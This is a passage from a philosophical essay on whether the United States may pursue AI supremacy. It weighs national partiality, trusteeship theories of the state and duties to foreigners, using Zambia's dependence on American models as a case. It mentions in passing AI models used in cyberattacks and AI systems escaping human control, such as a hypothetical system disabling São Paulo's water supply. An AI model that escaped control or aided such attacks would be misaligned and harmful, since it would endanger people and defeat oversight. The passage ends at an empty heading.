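Shue is less satisfied with geography as a way of deciding who helps whom. It made sense when people could do almost nothing for those far away, but technology has largely removed that limit. In defence against AI attacks, for example, a model that finds a weakness in an Ohio hospital's software can find the same weakness in a Zambian hospital's, and the obstacles to using the model there are mostly permission and money.

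Shue also thinks the world has not yet built the institutions it needs to share duties across borders. For AI, the two leading powers are partly to blame. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has held back an international framework for developing AI safely.

### A country with no frontier AI of its own

Suppose criminals break into Zambia's hospitals and central bank using a model built during the American-Chinese AI race. Roughly similar attacks have already happened elsewhere. In 2025 groups linked to China used Claude, an American model, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak. Attackers can also hurt people they didn't target. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a malicious program that accidentally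 spread to more than 200,000 computers around the world in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England.

Zambia's government is responsible for protecting Zambians, but its ability to do so depends partly on tools that other countries control. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. By June Anthropic had made the European Union an offer, but Chatham House warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security. Zambia benefits from such a scheme when Microsoft or Google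 fixes software that Zambian hospitals use, but nobody in the scheme has to examine systems that only Zambia uses.

Access can also end overnight. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that two weeks later Washington let the company supply some "trusted" American firms. On 1 July it lifted the order. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, writes that African governments had no warning or chance to appeal. She acknowledges that few institutions yet relied on these models,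 so the order probably did little damage. The order matters because one government could just as easily cut off a model that hospitals rely on.

Zambia could not quickly build a replacement. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity, China 10 per cent and all other countries 18 per cent. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, takes these estimates from the research group Epoch AI, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Abdillahi thinks that African countries could take five to ten years to build capacity together. Local data centres would help less than they seem to, because American export controls can reach an American company's equipment anywhere. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) adds that foreign-owned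 data centres may leave countries as dependent as before.

Zambia does have some options. Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that poorer countries are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states offer them more technology. This helps a hospital that needs an affordable model. But being able to change suppliers gives a country no say in how fast the suppliers race or how carefully they test what they build. Vashistha objects that most of the world has little influence over how AI is built, tested and governed, and more suppliers alone would not change that.

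If either of the two powers attacked Zambia's hospitals, it would break a duty not to harm, which every state has however responsibilities are divided among them. If criminals carried out the attack using a model that a company had rushed to release, the powers would bear a smaller share of the blame, depending on what they could have foreseen and prevented.

The United States and China would also have a duty to help, even if they had done nothing wrong. Goodin says that responsibility for people without a competent protector returns to states as a group, which lets each state wait for the others. But he says that a general duty to rescue falls on a particular person when she alone can carry it out. The United States and China are close to that position, because they have most of the relevant tools and expertise. They could warn Zambia about weaknesses, lend it vetted experts, or give its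 security agency supervised access to a defensive model. They need not publish models that would also help attackers. CircleID's *Africa's AI Governance Crisis Is Not a Regulatory Gap* similarly calls for treating technical help as "a shared obligation" rather than aid. John Rawls argued for a related duty of assistance on different grounds.

Job losses are a harder case. Suppose foreign companies replace Zambian call-centre staff with AI. Nobody has attacked Zambia, and a company may normally switch to a cheaper way of answering its phones. But Zambia's government must now support the people who lost their jobs without the taxes they paid, while most of the profits go abroad. *Building AI on African Terms* (Jili, 2026) reports African worries about both the lost jobs and the uneven gains. On Goodin's model, the powers may owe help because Zambia has too few resources for the people in its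 charge, whoever caused the shortage, just as they would after a drought. The race strengthens the claim only to the extent that it makes the losses come faster than Zambia can adapt, and companies would probably sell such systems without any race.

### What happens to loyalty

Many people will find this account of citizenship cold. A Zambian nurse who turns down a job in London to work in Lusaka may do so because Zambia is her country, and it would be odd to tell her that she is doing her assigned share of a duty owed to people everywhere. Philosophers who treat associative duties as basic think Goodin leaves out what makes compatriots special.

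Goodin can reply that his model explains what justifies special duties and need not describe what people feel. A good doctor cares about her patients and rarely thinks about how the hospital assigned them to her. Goodin gives national feeling a role in drawing borders, since people who enjoy helping each other may do it better. He also doubts that the best arguments for partiality, which concern close personal ties, extend very far to millions of compatriots who are strangers to each other.

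Goodin's argument is convincing for governments but less so for citizens. Suppose two equally competent governments agreed to swap all their citizens. Goodin could say that people would trust the new government less, so it would serve them worse. But most people would probably object even if every service improved, and their objection would have little to do with efficiency.

### Who gets to replace a failing protector

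Critics of Goodin's model object that if weak governments can lose their assignments, strong ones may be eager to take over, and the model would let a poor state become the colony of a rich one. Goodin answers that it would do so only if the poor state's citizens had no strong interest in governing themselves and the coloniser served them instead of exploiting them. At least one of these conditions nearly always fails, so the model hardly ever favours colonies in practice. This answer depends on the facts, so it will still not satisfy someone who thinks colonial rule is wrong in itself.

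A defender of AI supremacy could update the colonial argument and say that the United States should be lifeguard for the whole beach, because only a dominant power could stop AI attacks everywhere. But an official who seeks dominance because Americans come first does not offer Zambians equal protection, so by her own account she fails Goodin's second condition. If she does promise equal protection, she is making a separate argument, that American dominance would be best for the world. Either way, being the strongest swimmer does not entitle someone to appoint herself lifeguard. Goodin treats replacing an incompetent lifeguard as a question for "another level, and in another forum", and Zambia's hospitals can get help without anyone else governing Zambia.

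The terms of help can also weaken the government that receives it. Chatham House describes how countries might offer American or Chinese companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced AI, and warns that even this would not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. It recommends that they share information and bargain as a group, and Abdillahi wants African governments to do so through the African Union. If Goodin is right, the powers already owe these countries some of the protection they would be asking for, and may not demand control over their data or energy in return for it.

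## The state as trustee for its citizens, and what trustees owe outsiders

Goodin compared states to lawyers, who have special duties of loyalty to their clients. A lawyer is a fiduciary, someone entrusted with power over another person's interests who must use it loyally and carefully for that person. If a government is a fiduciary for its citizens, the case for AI supremacy looks stronger, because a trustee who gives away her beneficiary's money breaches her duty even when a stranger needs it more. But trustees must also respect other people's rights, and some legal scholars argue that states hold their power in trust for foreigners too.

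### From private trusts to governments

Suppose a farmer dies and leaves his farm to his ten-year-old daughter, with her aunt as trustee. The aunt can sell land, hire workers and borrow money, and the girl can't stop her. The law therefore imposes two main duties on the aunt. Under the duty of loyalty, she must run the farm for the girl's benefit, so she may not rent it to her husband at half the market price. Under the duty of care, she must run it competently, so she may not stake everything on one risky crop.

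Writers have compared rulers to trustees since ancient times. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, cite Cicero, who thought a government must serve the people in its care as a trustee does, and James Madison, who called the American federal and state governments "agents and trustees of the people". Gowder (2018), in *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law*, a review of Criddle and Fox-Decent's book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, explains that citizens are as vulnerable to officials' decisions as clients are to their lawyers'. He also notes that a trustee's duties don't depend on consent. A guardian has duties to a baby who never agreed to anything, so a government can have duties to people who never agreed to be its citizens.

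### The loyal trustee's case for supremacy

An official could argue for AI supremacy in the same terms. Citizens depend on the state for their defence much as the girl depends on her aunt. A family in Ohio can't build a missile shield or find out whether a new Chinese model could shut down the local power grid, so officials must deal with such threats for them. If an official could protect these families by keeping a commanding lead in AI, but gave it up because the world as a whole would gain, she would be giving away something that wasn't hers. The aunt would be doing the same if she gave the farm, rather than her own savings, to famine relief.

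This is probably the best version of the argument from protecting citizens. It doesn't require believing that Americans matter more than Kenyans, just as the aunt can put her niece first without thinking her more important than a hungry child. It also supports a duty to put citizens first, not just a permission, because a trustee has no right to waive her beneficiary's claims.

But a trustee's duty to look after her beneficiary's interests does not require her to put the beneficiary ahead of everyone else. The aunt does not have to make the farm the largest in the county. Loyalty calls for supremacy only if citizens would be less safe without it, so this version of the argument still needs NECESSITY and SAFETY. The duty of care may also count against a race. An official who expected companies to lose control of their AI systems would breach that duty by staking her citizens' lives on winning,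 just as the aunt would by staking the farm on a single crop. Luban (2018), in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, adds that a government is responsible to its citizens' grandchildren, so it must sometimes accept short-term sacrifices to manage threats that no state can control alone.

Private law may also be a poor guide to politics. Davis (2018), in *The Private Law State*, argues that its detailed rules fit governments poorly, and that stating them more abstractly to improve the fit makes them less able to settle disputes. A rule against giving away trust property works for a farm held in trust for one child. The American government has more than 300 million beneficiaries, including chip engineers who gain from a race with China and soybean farmers who would lose Chinese customers if it turned into a trade war. Trump and Amodei can both accept a general duty of loyalty to Americans and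 still disagree about how fast to develop AI. Davis thinks private law offers useful methods for reasoning about power. But if he is right about its limits, calling the government a trustee can't by itself settle whether it should pursue AI supremacy.

### What a trustee may do to other people

Suppose the farm runs short of water. The aunt may drill a well or outbid the neighbours for a water licence, but she may not dam a stream that belongs to them. Doing it for her niece would be no defence, because she exercises the girl's rights on her behalf, and the girl has no right to the neighbours' water. Likewise, a lawyer may present only the evidence that helps his client, but may not forge a contract. The legal scholar Andrew Gold, whom Criddle and Fox-Decent cite, notes that on the standard view people must obey the law because it is the law, so a fiduciary can't break it just because doing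 so would be profitable.

Being a trustee gives an official a reason to put citizens first, but it doesn't give her new rights against foreigners. She may fund better laboratories than China has. The duties she has to foreigners regardless of that role determine whether she may also restrict chip exports, or let companies run risks that could kill people abroad. Those duties depend partly on how much it matters whether she harms foreigners or only fails to help them.

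A defender of supremacy may reply that the neighbours can sue the aunt, whereas no court or police force reliably protects countries from each other. If a neighbour were armed and threatening the girl, and the sheriff never came, the aunt could do things that would normally be wrong. This is a good reply about China if China threatens American lives. But one neighbour's threat would not entitle the aunt to take control of the whole valley. Brazil and Zambia threaten nobody with AI, yet they too would come under the leading state's power.

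Some people think a government may serve only its citizens and owes foreigners nothing, because people set up a state to advance their own interests and the government is simply their agent. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls this the discretionary association view in *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999). On this view, a government that spent its citizens' money on stopping a genocide abroad would be misusing it, unless the citizens had authorised the spending or gained from it.

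Buchanan rejects this picture because he thinks everyone has a limited duty to help ensure that all people live under institutions that protect their basic rights. People can't escape that duty by forming an association, and the state is the best tool they have for fulfilling it. So a government that helps foreigners may be carrying out its citizens' own duties. Unlike Goodin's objection to the mutual-benefit account, this criticism would apply even to a country that chose its members for what they contribute.

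Buchanan's argument defeats the extreme form of PRIORITY, on which foreigners count for nothing. It is less effective against a moderate form, because a limited duty to help foreigners would rarely require a people to accept serious danger. An official could accept the whole argument and still think that American safety comes first.

### Power held for everyone subject to it

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent think a state has authority only if it acts as a trustee for everyone subject to its power. This goes further than Buchanan's view, which allows a government to be a trustee for its citizens alone, though one that helps them do their duty to others.

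In *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018), Fox-Decent and Criddle start from Kant's idea that each person has a right to as much freedom as anyone else. If one farmer could decide where his neighbour put his fence, the neighbour would be subject to the farmer's will, however fair the decisions were. A state solves this problem by making laws for both of them, but it is also far more dangerous than any neighbour. Fox-Decent and Criddle therefore argue that international law lets states have public powers only if they use them in the name of, or on behalf of, every person subject to those powers. A government can require health warnings on cigarette packets on behalf of smokers, but it can't torture someone on that person's behalf.

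*The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009) derives human rights from a state's duty to provide equal security under the rule of law to everyone subject to its power, citizen or not. An American official who detains a terrorism suspect abroad must treat him humanely, because otherwise she could not claim any authority to hold him that he had reason to accept. Refugees have a claim on all states together, because states have divided up the earth's surface and a woman whom no state would admit would be trespassing wherever she stood.

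On this theory, a state can wrong people either by using them merely as means or by dominating them, that is, holding arbitrary power over them. Domination is wrong, the two scholars say, "whether or not the power is ever in fact used abusively". They don't discuss AI supremacy, but it seems a clear case of domination. A state that could override any other state's resistance would have this kind of power over people everywhere, even if it treated them kindly.

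One reply is that the principle denies states a right to dictate to each other but does not require them to be equally strong. The United States is already far stronger than Jamaica, and international law still treats them as equals. That is true, but Jamaica now gets some protection from other powers and from the losses an attacker would risk. If the United States had AI supremacy, Jamaica's legal equality would depend entirely on American restraint. A better reply is that China would dominate everyone if America didn't. If so, concern about domination is a reason to prevent Chinese supremacy, but not to prefer American supremacy to a world in which no country has it.

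Gowder doubts that the idea of using people as means helps much here. Governments constantly sacrifice some people's interests to others', and he can't see how to use the idea to tell acceptable sacrifices from wrongful ones. A bombing raid that stops a genocide but kills ten civilians may be justified, while the firebombing of Dresden, which killed many thousands, may not be. Yet in both cases the attackers knowingly sacrificed innocent people for a military goal. The idea is similarly hard to apply to the AI race. A kidnapper needs his hostage, but an American company gains nothing from endangering Brazilians, so it isn't obvious that the company is using them.

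Gowder thinks the ban on domination explains more, because it requires interventions to be approved by international bodies that answer to the people who might be hurt. Fox-Decent suggested a different answer to him by email. He said a state can plausibly act on behalf of even the people harmed by a humanitarian intervention, whereas the Allies didn't bomb Dresden on behalf of its residents. By that test, a government that races for AI supremacy because it puts Americans first can't claim to act on behalf of the Brazilians it endangers, unless it argues instead that an American victory would be best for the world.

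Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob object to reading international law in fiduciary terms. They argue that fiduciary duties govern how people think as well as what they do, whereas international law requires only compliance. A president who kept an AI treaty purely to win a peace prize would satisfy international law, but a loyal fiduciary has to care about her beneficiaries for their own sake. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that private law often imposes fiduciary duties on strangers, and that their motives are mostly irrelevant to it. This seems right, since an aunt who disliked her niece but ran the farm well would break no legal duty. The objection also matters less to a moral argument than to a legal one, because Leib and Galoob allow that the fiduciary theory may describe a standard worth aiming at.

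### Foreigners harmed from a distance

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI system, which then disables the water supply in São Paulo, and a woman there dies. It is unclear whether she was subject to American power. Fox-Decent and Criddle discuss detainees and refugees, whom a state holds or turns away, but no American official ever made a decision about this woman, and she never lived under American law. Fox-Decent and Criddle write that the state is a trustee for people "amenable to the relevant authority's jurisdiction", which on a strict reading excludes her.

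A state could owe more to a prisoner than to someone its policies kill, absurd as that may seem, because being subject to power is different from being affected by it. When the American central bank raises interest rates, Brazilian borrowers suffer, but hardly anyone would say that it governs Brazil. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, cites two ways of drawing the line. Nancy Fraser would count everyone who lives under a structure of governance that sets the ground rules for their dealings with each other. Goodin would count everyone whom a decision might affect. His rule would include the Brazilian borrowers, but it would also include nearly everybody for nearly every decision.

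Whether a state exercises power directly over outsiders probably depends on the policy. If the American government uses AI to attack a foreign city's computers, it exercises power directly over the residents. If it merely lets companies take risks, it doesn't exercise that kind of power over the people at risk, although it may wrong them in some other way.

In their 2009 article, Fox-Decent and Criddle trace the state's duty to its "irresistible sovereign powers", and a state with AI supremacy would have irresistible power over people everywhere. Blake's account tied a state's duties to actual coercion, but on Fox-Decent and Criddle's account the capacity to coerce might be enough. If so, a United States that achieved supremacy in order to put Americans first would become a trustee for far more people.

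Critics could answer that strength alone doesn't make anyone a trustee. An armed burglar has irresistible power over a family, but he isn't their guardian. This is a fair point about the word "sovereign", but it doesn't help the leading state. If that state isn't a trustee for the foreigners in its power, it has no authority over them and simply dominates them.

Criddle and Fox-Decent's latest book, *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026), offers a way round the problem, because the duties it describes are ones states owe each other. They argue that states must cooperate on matters of international concern even when no treaty requires it, because states are legal equals and none may judge its own case when a matter also falls under another's authority. States in this position must consult and negotiate in good faith and, if they can't agree, turn to mediation, arbitration or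 a court. The book draws this pattern from existing law on subjects such as rivers, oceans and pollution. In 2024, for instance, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must work together to protect the oceans from greenhouse gases.

The book mentions AI only in passing, but its reasoning applies to the AI race. The United States has authority over laboratories in California, and Brazil has authority to protect people in São Paulo. If a decision about the laboratories could kill those people, neither government should settle the matter alone. The duty to cooperate wouldn't require Washington to reach an agreement or give up its lead, but Washington would have to negotiate in good faith, which it could hardly do after deciding to accept nothing less than unchallengeable dominance. Criddle and Fox-Decent admit that states have only partly accepted such duties,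 and several powerful ones have been moving away from international courts and treaties.

### Weighing, hearing and giving reasons

Benvenisti argues that a state has duties to everyone its policies affect, so he doesn't need to decide who is subject to its power. He compares the world to a crowded block of flats that its two hundred families cannot leave. Families may look after their own children first, but they may not remove a supporting wall without considering the people upstairs.

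*AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti 2013), an online discussion of Benvenisti's article, gives three grounds for treating states as trustees of humanity. The first is that peoples can't govern themselves if they have no say in other countries' decisions that shape their lives. The second is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so states must explain why they may keep parts of it for themselves. The first ground is the most convincing for AI, while the third is harder to apply because a software model isn't part of the earth.

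Benvenisti draws only modest duties from these grounds. A state must take foreigners' interests into account, give those it affects a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. It must also answer to foreigners to some degree, which includes giving them reasons, but it may still give priority to its own citizens. States have these duties whether or not other states do the same, though a lack of reciprocity can affect what they should decide. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2015), he says he doesn't aim to redistribute wealth. He thinks a voice would let poor outsiders act for themselves, while global taxes would still treat them as objects of other people's decisions.

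In his contribution to the symposium, the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden objects that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth, and that humanity never met to hand out territory to states. The second objection doesn't affect Benvenisti's argument about self-government, and most people who accept DUTY already believe in equal worth. McCrudden is more persuasive when he denies that the duties are minimal. They cover every decision that could harm anyone abroad, and American decisions about AI could affect billions of people. In practice, officials would have to hear those people through their governments or bodies such as the African Union, which may not speak for everyone.

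McCrudden also suspects Benvenisti of paternalism towards weak states, and notes that Haiti would owe the United States the same duties that the United States owes Haiti. Benvenisti replies that the duties he proposes limit what powerful states may do and give them no right to intervene anywhere. That answers the worry about empire, but a poor government might still struggle to carry out the consultations.

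McCrudden suggests that we could do without trusteeship and appeal instead to enlightened self-interest, promises or shared membership of a community. Self-interest does support some openness about AI. If a Brazilian engineer finds a dangerous flaw in an American model, Americans benefit when their government listens to her. But self-interest gives Americans no reason to listen when they would gain from something that harms Brazilians, which is when Brazilians most need to be heard.

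Luban thinks Benvenisti avoids the hard question by concentrating on cases where states can help foreigners without any sacrifice by their citizens. Luban's own answer is that citizens are part of humanity and have a long-term interest in controlling shared dangers. This works well for loss of control of AI, which would kill Americans too, but less well for an AI lead that made Americans safer by making everyone else dependent on them. Luban accepts that responsibilities to humanity are not yet legal obligations, though he thinks they should gradually become so.

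The idea has since gained some legal standing. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing what the present generation owes to later ones. *Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2026) argues that the opinion supports Benvenisti's theory, because the court rejected the view that a state is responsible only for matters at home and required states to consider others. It adds that trusteeship can determine when states' obligations over greenhouse gases arise, a question the court left open.

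Benvenisti reads the opinion hopefully, since the phrase is his own. Advisory opinions don't bind states, and this one concerned the climate. The court used the phrase about people not yet born, not about foreigners alive today. So the phrase would apply more easily to an AI disaster that deprived future people of a decent life, or of any life, than to a decision about who may buy American chips.

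### An order to cut off foreigners

The American order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models to keep dangerous abilities away from them. Benvenisti's duties would not have required the government to ignore that danger for the sake of a hospital in Lusaka.

It would, however, have had to find out which foreigners used the models and what for. A hospital repairing its computers had a different claim from an anonymous customer testing ways to break into banks. If officials feared an attack that night, they could reasonably have acted first and listened afterwards. But they could then have given African governments a way to object within days. They could also have described the danger in general terms without telling attackers how to exploit it.

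On Benvenisti's view, when Washington began to restore access for trusted American firms, it should have asked whether any foreign hospitals or central banks were equally safe to trust. If they were, letting them back in would have placed no burden on Americans, and their nationality was no reason to keep them waiting. If checking an office in Lusaka was slower and less reliable than checking one in Seattle, that was a real burden, and Washington could put Americans first unless the hospitals faced a catastrophe.

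The duties would therefore have affected how the government carried out the order, and for how long, more than whether it issued the order. China would have the same duties if it cut foreigners off from a Chinese model. A government can meet all of them and still seek a commanding lead, as long as it listens and explains itself. This makes Benvenisti's proposal easy to accept, but it also means his minimal duties can't settle whether supremacy is justified.

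### A legal duty to regulate catastrophic risk

International law may already require more than this when a technology could kill people. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is.

The argument combines the precautionary principle with the right to life, both drawn from international law. The precautionary principle says that when serious and irreversible harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying action to prevent it. The right to life forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and also requires them to protect people from other threats. This duty to protect matters most for AI, because human rights law doesn't bind private companies directly. A state can break the law by letting a company endanger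 lives, even if no official develops or uses the technology.

A threat need not be imminent for this duty to apply. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In a later case about Australia, it considered the danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must assess the risks of AI as it develops and set up a system to license and supervise the companies that build it, though they leave the details to others.

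They think the duty also covers people abroad, and they rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court said that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage to people outside its territory if the damage comes from activities that began inside its territory or that the state effectively controlled. They say the same principle "clearly" applies to AI. If so, the woman in São Paulo has a claim because the danger came from California, whether or not America ever governed her.

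"Clearly" is too strong. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because those countries did not have jurisdiction over them. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but has long denied that it applies outside American territory, and China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life binds all states as customary law, whatever treaties they have joined. But they admit that lawyers disagree about the precautionary principle, and some think it permits states to act without requiring them to.

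The legal scholar John McGinnis objects to precaution itself. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and its dangers only speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The case for waiting has also weakened since they wrote. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face killed nobody, but it showed that loss of control isn't purely imaginary.

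A legal duty to regulate wouldn't stop the United States from leading. American companies could stay ahead of Chinese ones while passing the same safety checks, and the government could still refuse to sell its best chips to a rival. But the duty would rule out skipping the checks in order to win. If Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, an official who let companies skip the checks for Americans' sake would be in the same position as the aunt who dammed her neighbours' stream.

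## Withholding benefits from foreigners and putting them at risk

On the common view, close ties strengthen our duties to help but don't weaken our duties not to harm. A mother with one loaf of bread may feed her own child before the hungry child next door, but she may not injure that child so that her own can take his place on the school team.

If that is right, whether a government may put its citizens first depends on how it treats foreigners in doing so. PRIORITY is much more plausible when it lets American hospitals use a new AI system before Kenyan ones than when it lets American agents wreck a Chinese laboratory. Many policies in the AI race are harder to classify, because they stop foreigners from buying something they want or expose them to a risk of harm that may never happen.

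### How far a parent may go

In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that even a parent's freedom to favour her child depends on what she is doing to other people. She has the most freedom when she is giving something away, so she may buy her son an expensive present even if the money would do more good spent on toys for poorer children. When people are in danger, she may still save her own child rather than two strangers if she can't save all three. But she may not kill an innocent child for his organs, even if that is the only way to save two children of her own.

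McMahan thinks similar limits apply between members of a nation and are probably stricter, because the tie is weaker. So American engineers who could protect either Ohio's electricity grid or two foreign grids from a cyberattack might be allowed to choose Ohio's, but they may not bring down a foreign grid to keep Ohio's running.

His account of what compatriots owe each other helps to explain the limit. He thinks they have duties of fair play because they cooperate with one another, and duties of gratitude because their nation has given them a language and institutions, among other things. He doesn't think sharing a culture or national character is enough to create special duties, since many members of a nation lack its supposed virtues and many outsiders have them. Duties of fair play and gratitude resemble debts, which we have to pay with what belongs to us, so a man can't repay his sister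 with money he stole from a stranger.

Even some defenders of national loyalty think it does not justify harming foreigners to protect compatriots. Miller thinks governments may favour their own people when they give help, but that duties not to harm require strict impartiality. He would not switch a runaway trolley away from a compatriot if it would then hit a foreigner.

There are also limits on what a parent may give a child. A mother judging an essay competition may not favor her daughter, because the prize should go to whoever deserves it. So before we decide that a government may keep the benefits of AI for its citizens, we need to know whether foreigners already have some claim to them.

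### When rules do the harm

Thomas Pogge (1996), in *The Bounds of Nationalism*, argues that people may give their compatriots priority only within limits, and that this priority can't justify current inequalities between countries. In his work on world poverty, he argues that rich countries shape and enforce economic rules that foreseeably and avoidably keep people poor, rather than merely failing to help them. For example, existing rules let whoever controls a country's government sell its natural resources. If such rules harm people, the rich countries that uphold them are breaking a duty not to harm, and they can't excuse this by saying their own citizens come first.

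Mathias Risse disputes the claim about harm, arguing that the global order can plausibly be credited with much of the improvement in human well-being over the past 200 years. But a rule can leave people better off than their grandparents and still worse off than they would have been under a fairer one, so whether it harms them depends partly on the comparison. Uwe Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objects that Pogge moves too quickly from what states do to what individuals are responsible for. This objection may reassure individual taxpayers, but it doesn't help a government defend its own policy.

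Pogge wrote about poverty, but the countries leading in AI also make rules about who may buy chips and use AI models. A country that lacks AI because another state forbade the sale has a different complaint from one that was never offered any.

### Killing to protect one's own

Some philosophers think special ties can outweigh even the duty not to kill. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka (2005) imagines a man who can save a girl from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks a stranger may not throw it but the girl's father may, even if it will kill more than one bystander, provided he isn't aiming at them. He thinks nations may likewise give some preference to their own civilians over enemy civilians whom they kill unintentionally.

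Hurka had earlier asked, in *The Justification of National Partiality*, whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or favouring one's race, which most people condemn. On his account, which the philosopher Jeremy Davis (2021) sets out in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, people have reason to favour those with whom they share a history of doing good or suffering evil. The reason is stronger the more they have interacted and the more good they have done together. Two Americans who have never met have interacted far less than a father and daughter, but the two Americans have both helped to maintain courts, schools and hospitals. This gives national ties some weight, though it is much less clear that it gives them enough to excuse killing.

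Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, defends such killing at greater length. He starts from the fact that many people killed in war, including many soldiers, have done too little to lose their right to life. If we may never kill such people, we have to be pacifists. Lazar thinks duties to protect family, friends and comrades can justify some of these killings, and he argues for this with three cases.

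In the first case, a meteor will kill five people unless a woman fires a missile that diverts it onto one other person. Most people think she may fire. In the second, one meteor is heading for her daughter and another for five strangers, and she has one missile, which could divert either meteor into an empty field. Lazar thinks she may save her daughter, and probably must. In the third, a single meteor is heading for her daughter, and she can divert it only onto a stranger. Lazar concludes that she should divert it, because if saving the five matters more than not killing the one, and saving her daughter matters more than saving the five, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing the one.

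He illustrates the reasoning with invented numbers. The woman's reasons against killing the stranger total 1,000. Her reasons for saving five strangers total 1,050, or 210 each, and her reasons for saving her daughter total 1,100. Her reasons for saving a compatriot she had never met would total 210 plus whatever citizenship added, so citizenship would have to add almost 800 before she could kill a foreigner to save the compatriot.

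Lazar distinguishes two ways a relationship can strengthen a duty. It can require us to make greater sacrifices ourselves, as when a father risks drowning to save his son, or it can let us impose greater burdens on other people. Most of us readily accept that we should sacrifice more for fellow citizens, and we pay taxes for each other's defence. Whenever AI supremacy harms foreigners, the case for it also depends on our being allowed to impose greater burdens on them for our compatriots' sake.

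The argument is also narrow. In one-for-one cases, it permits killing someone only as a foreseen side effect, and only if the killer gains nothing from the victim's being there. It rests on close personal ties. An earlier version (Lazar 2010) also appealed to ties between compatriots, but Lazar later set those aside as more contentious. The argument covers only threats to people's vital interests, so it can't justify a war over territory or political institutions alone. The economic benefits and control over technical standards that the Action Plan is meant to secure would be harder still to defend this way.

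McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, replies that the woman in these cases redirects an existing danger, whereas soldiers nearly always create a new one. He thinks she would have to let the meteor fall if she could save her daughter only by setting off a bomb that killed a bystander. He adds that if any tie could justify creating such a danger, it would be one like a parent's to a child, not a neighbour's.

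Lazar answers in *A Reply to McMahan* that many of the soldiers killed in ordinary wars have kept their right to life, so anyone who thinks such wars can be right must defend the killing as a lesser evil. That is plausible, but a lesser-evil defence compares the harm someone does with the harm she prevents. It can succeed without appeal to loyalty, as it does when the woman saves five strangers.

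### Situations that national ties cover

Davis argues that some ties give us reason to favour people only in certain situations and with certain goods. A trade unionist should support her fellow members in a wage dispute, but she has no special reason to help them refinance their mortgages. A parent's concern for a child has no such limits. Davis thinks fellow citizenship is more like union membership, although citizenship covers much more, including health, safety and education.

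Suppose a plane crashes on a remote island, and the survivors come from many countries. Davis thinks a Canadian survivor would have no special reason to share her water with other Canadians, since their nationality has nothing to do with their situation. If a Canadian naval ship arrived with limited room, its crew would have a reason to take the Canadians, because the navy is an institution that Canadians share. The crew of a Canadian fishing boat would have no such reason and should take whoever most needed help.

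Davis uses these cases against Cécile Fabre, David Lefkowitz and Miller, who appeal to examples in which a private person may not put a compatriot's life before a foreigner's. Fabre and Lefkowitz conclude that a nation at war may not do so either. Davis replies that war threatens the institutions citizens share, and that enemies often attack people because of their nationality, so national ties can matter in war even if they don't on the island.

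Davis's view is compatible with Lazar's and is not a reply to it. Davis says his argument shows only that national ties are relevant in war. He leaves open whether they are strong enough to justify serious harm to outsiders, which is what a defender of AI supremacy would most need to know.

On his view, a government agency that gives American hospitals first use of a defensive model resembles the naval crew. A private company resembles the fishing boat, so it would need some other reason to put Americans first, such as being able to check them more easily. The kind of danger matters too. A Chinese cyberattack aimed at Americans would make their nationality relevant, whereas an AI system that escaped human control would probably threaten people regardless of nationality. American officials could still care most about Americans in that case, because they act through an institution they share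 with Americans.

### A small chance of harm

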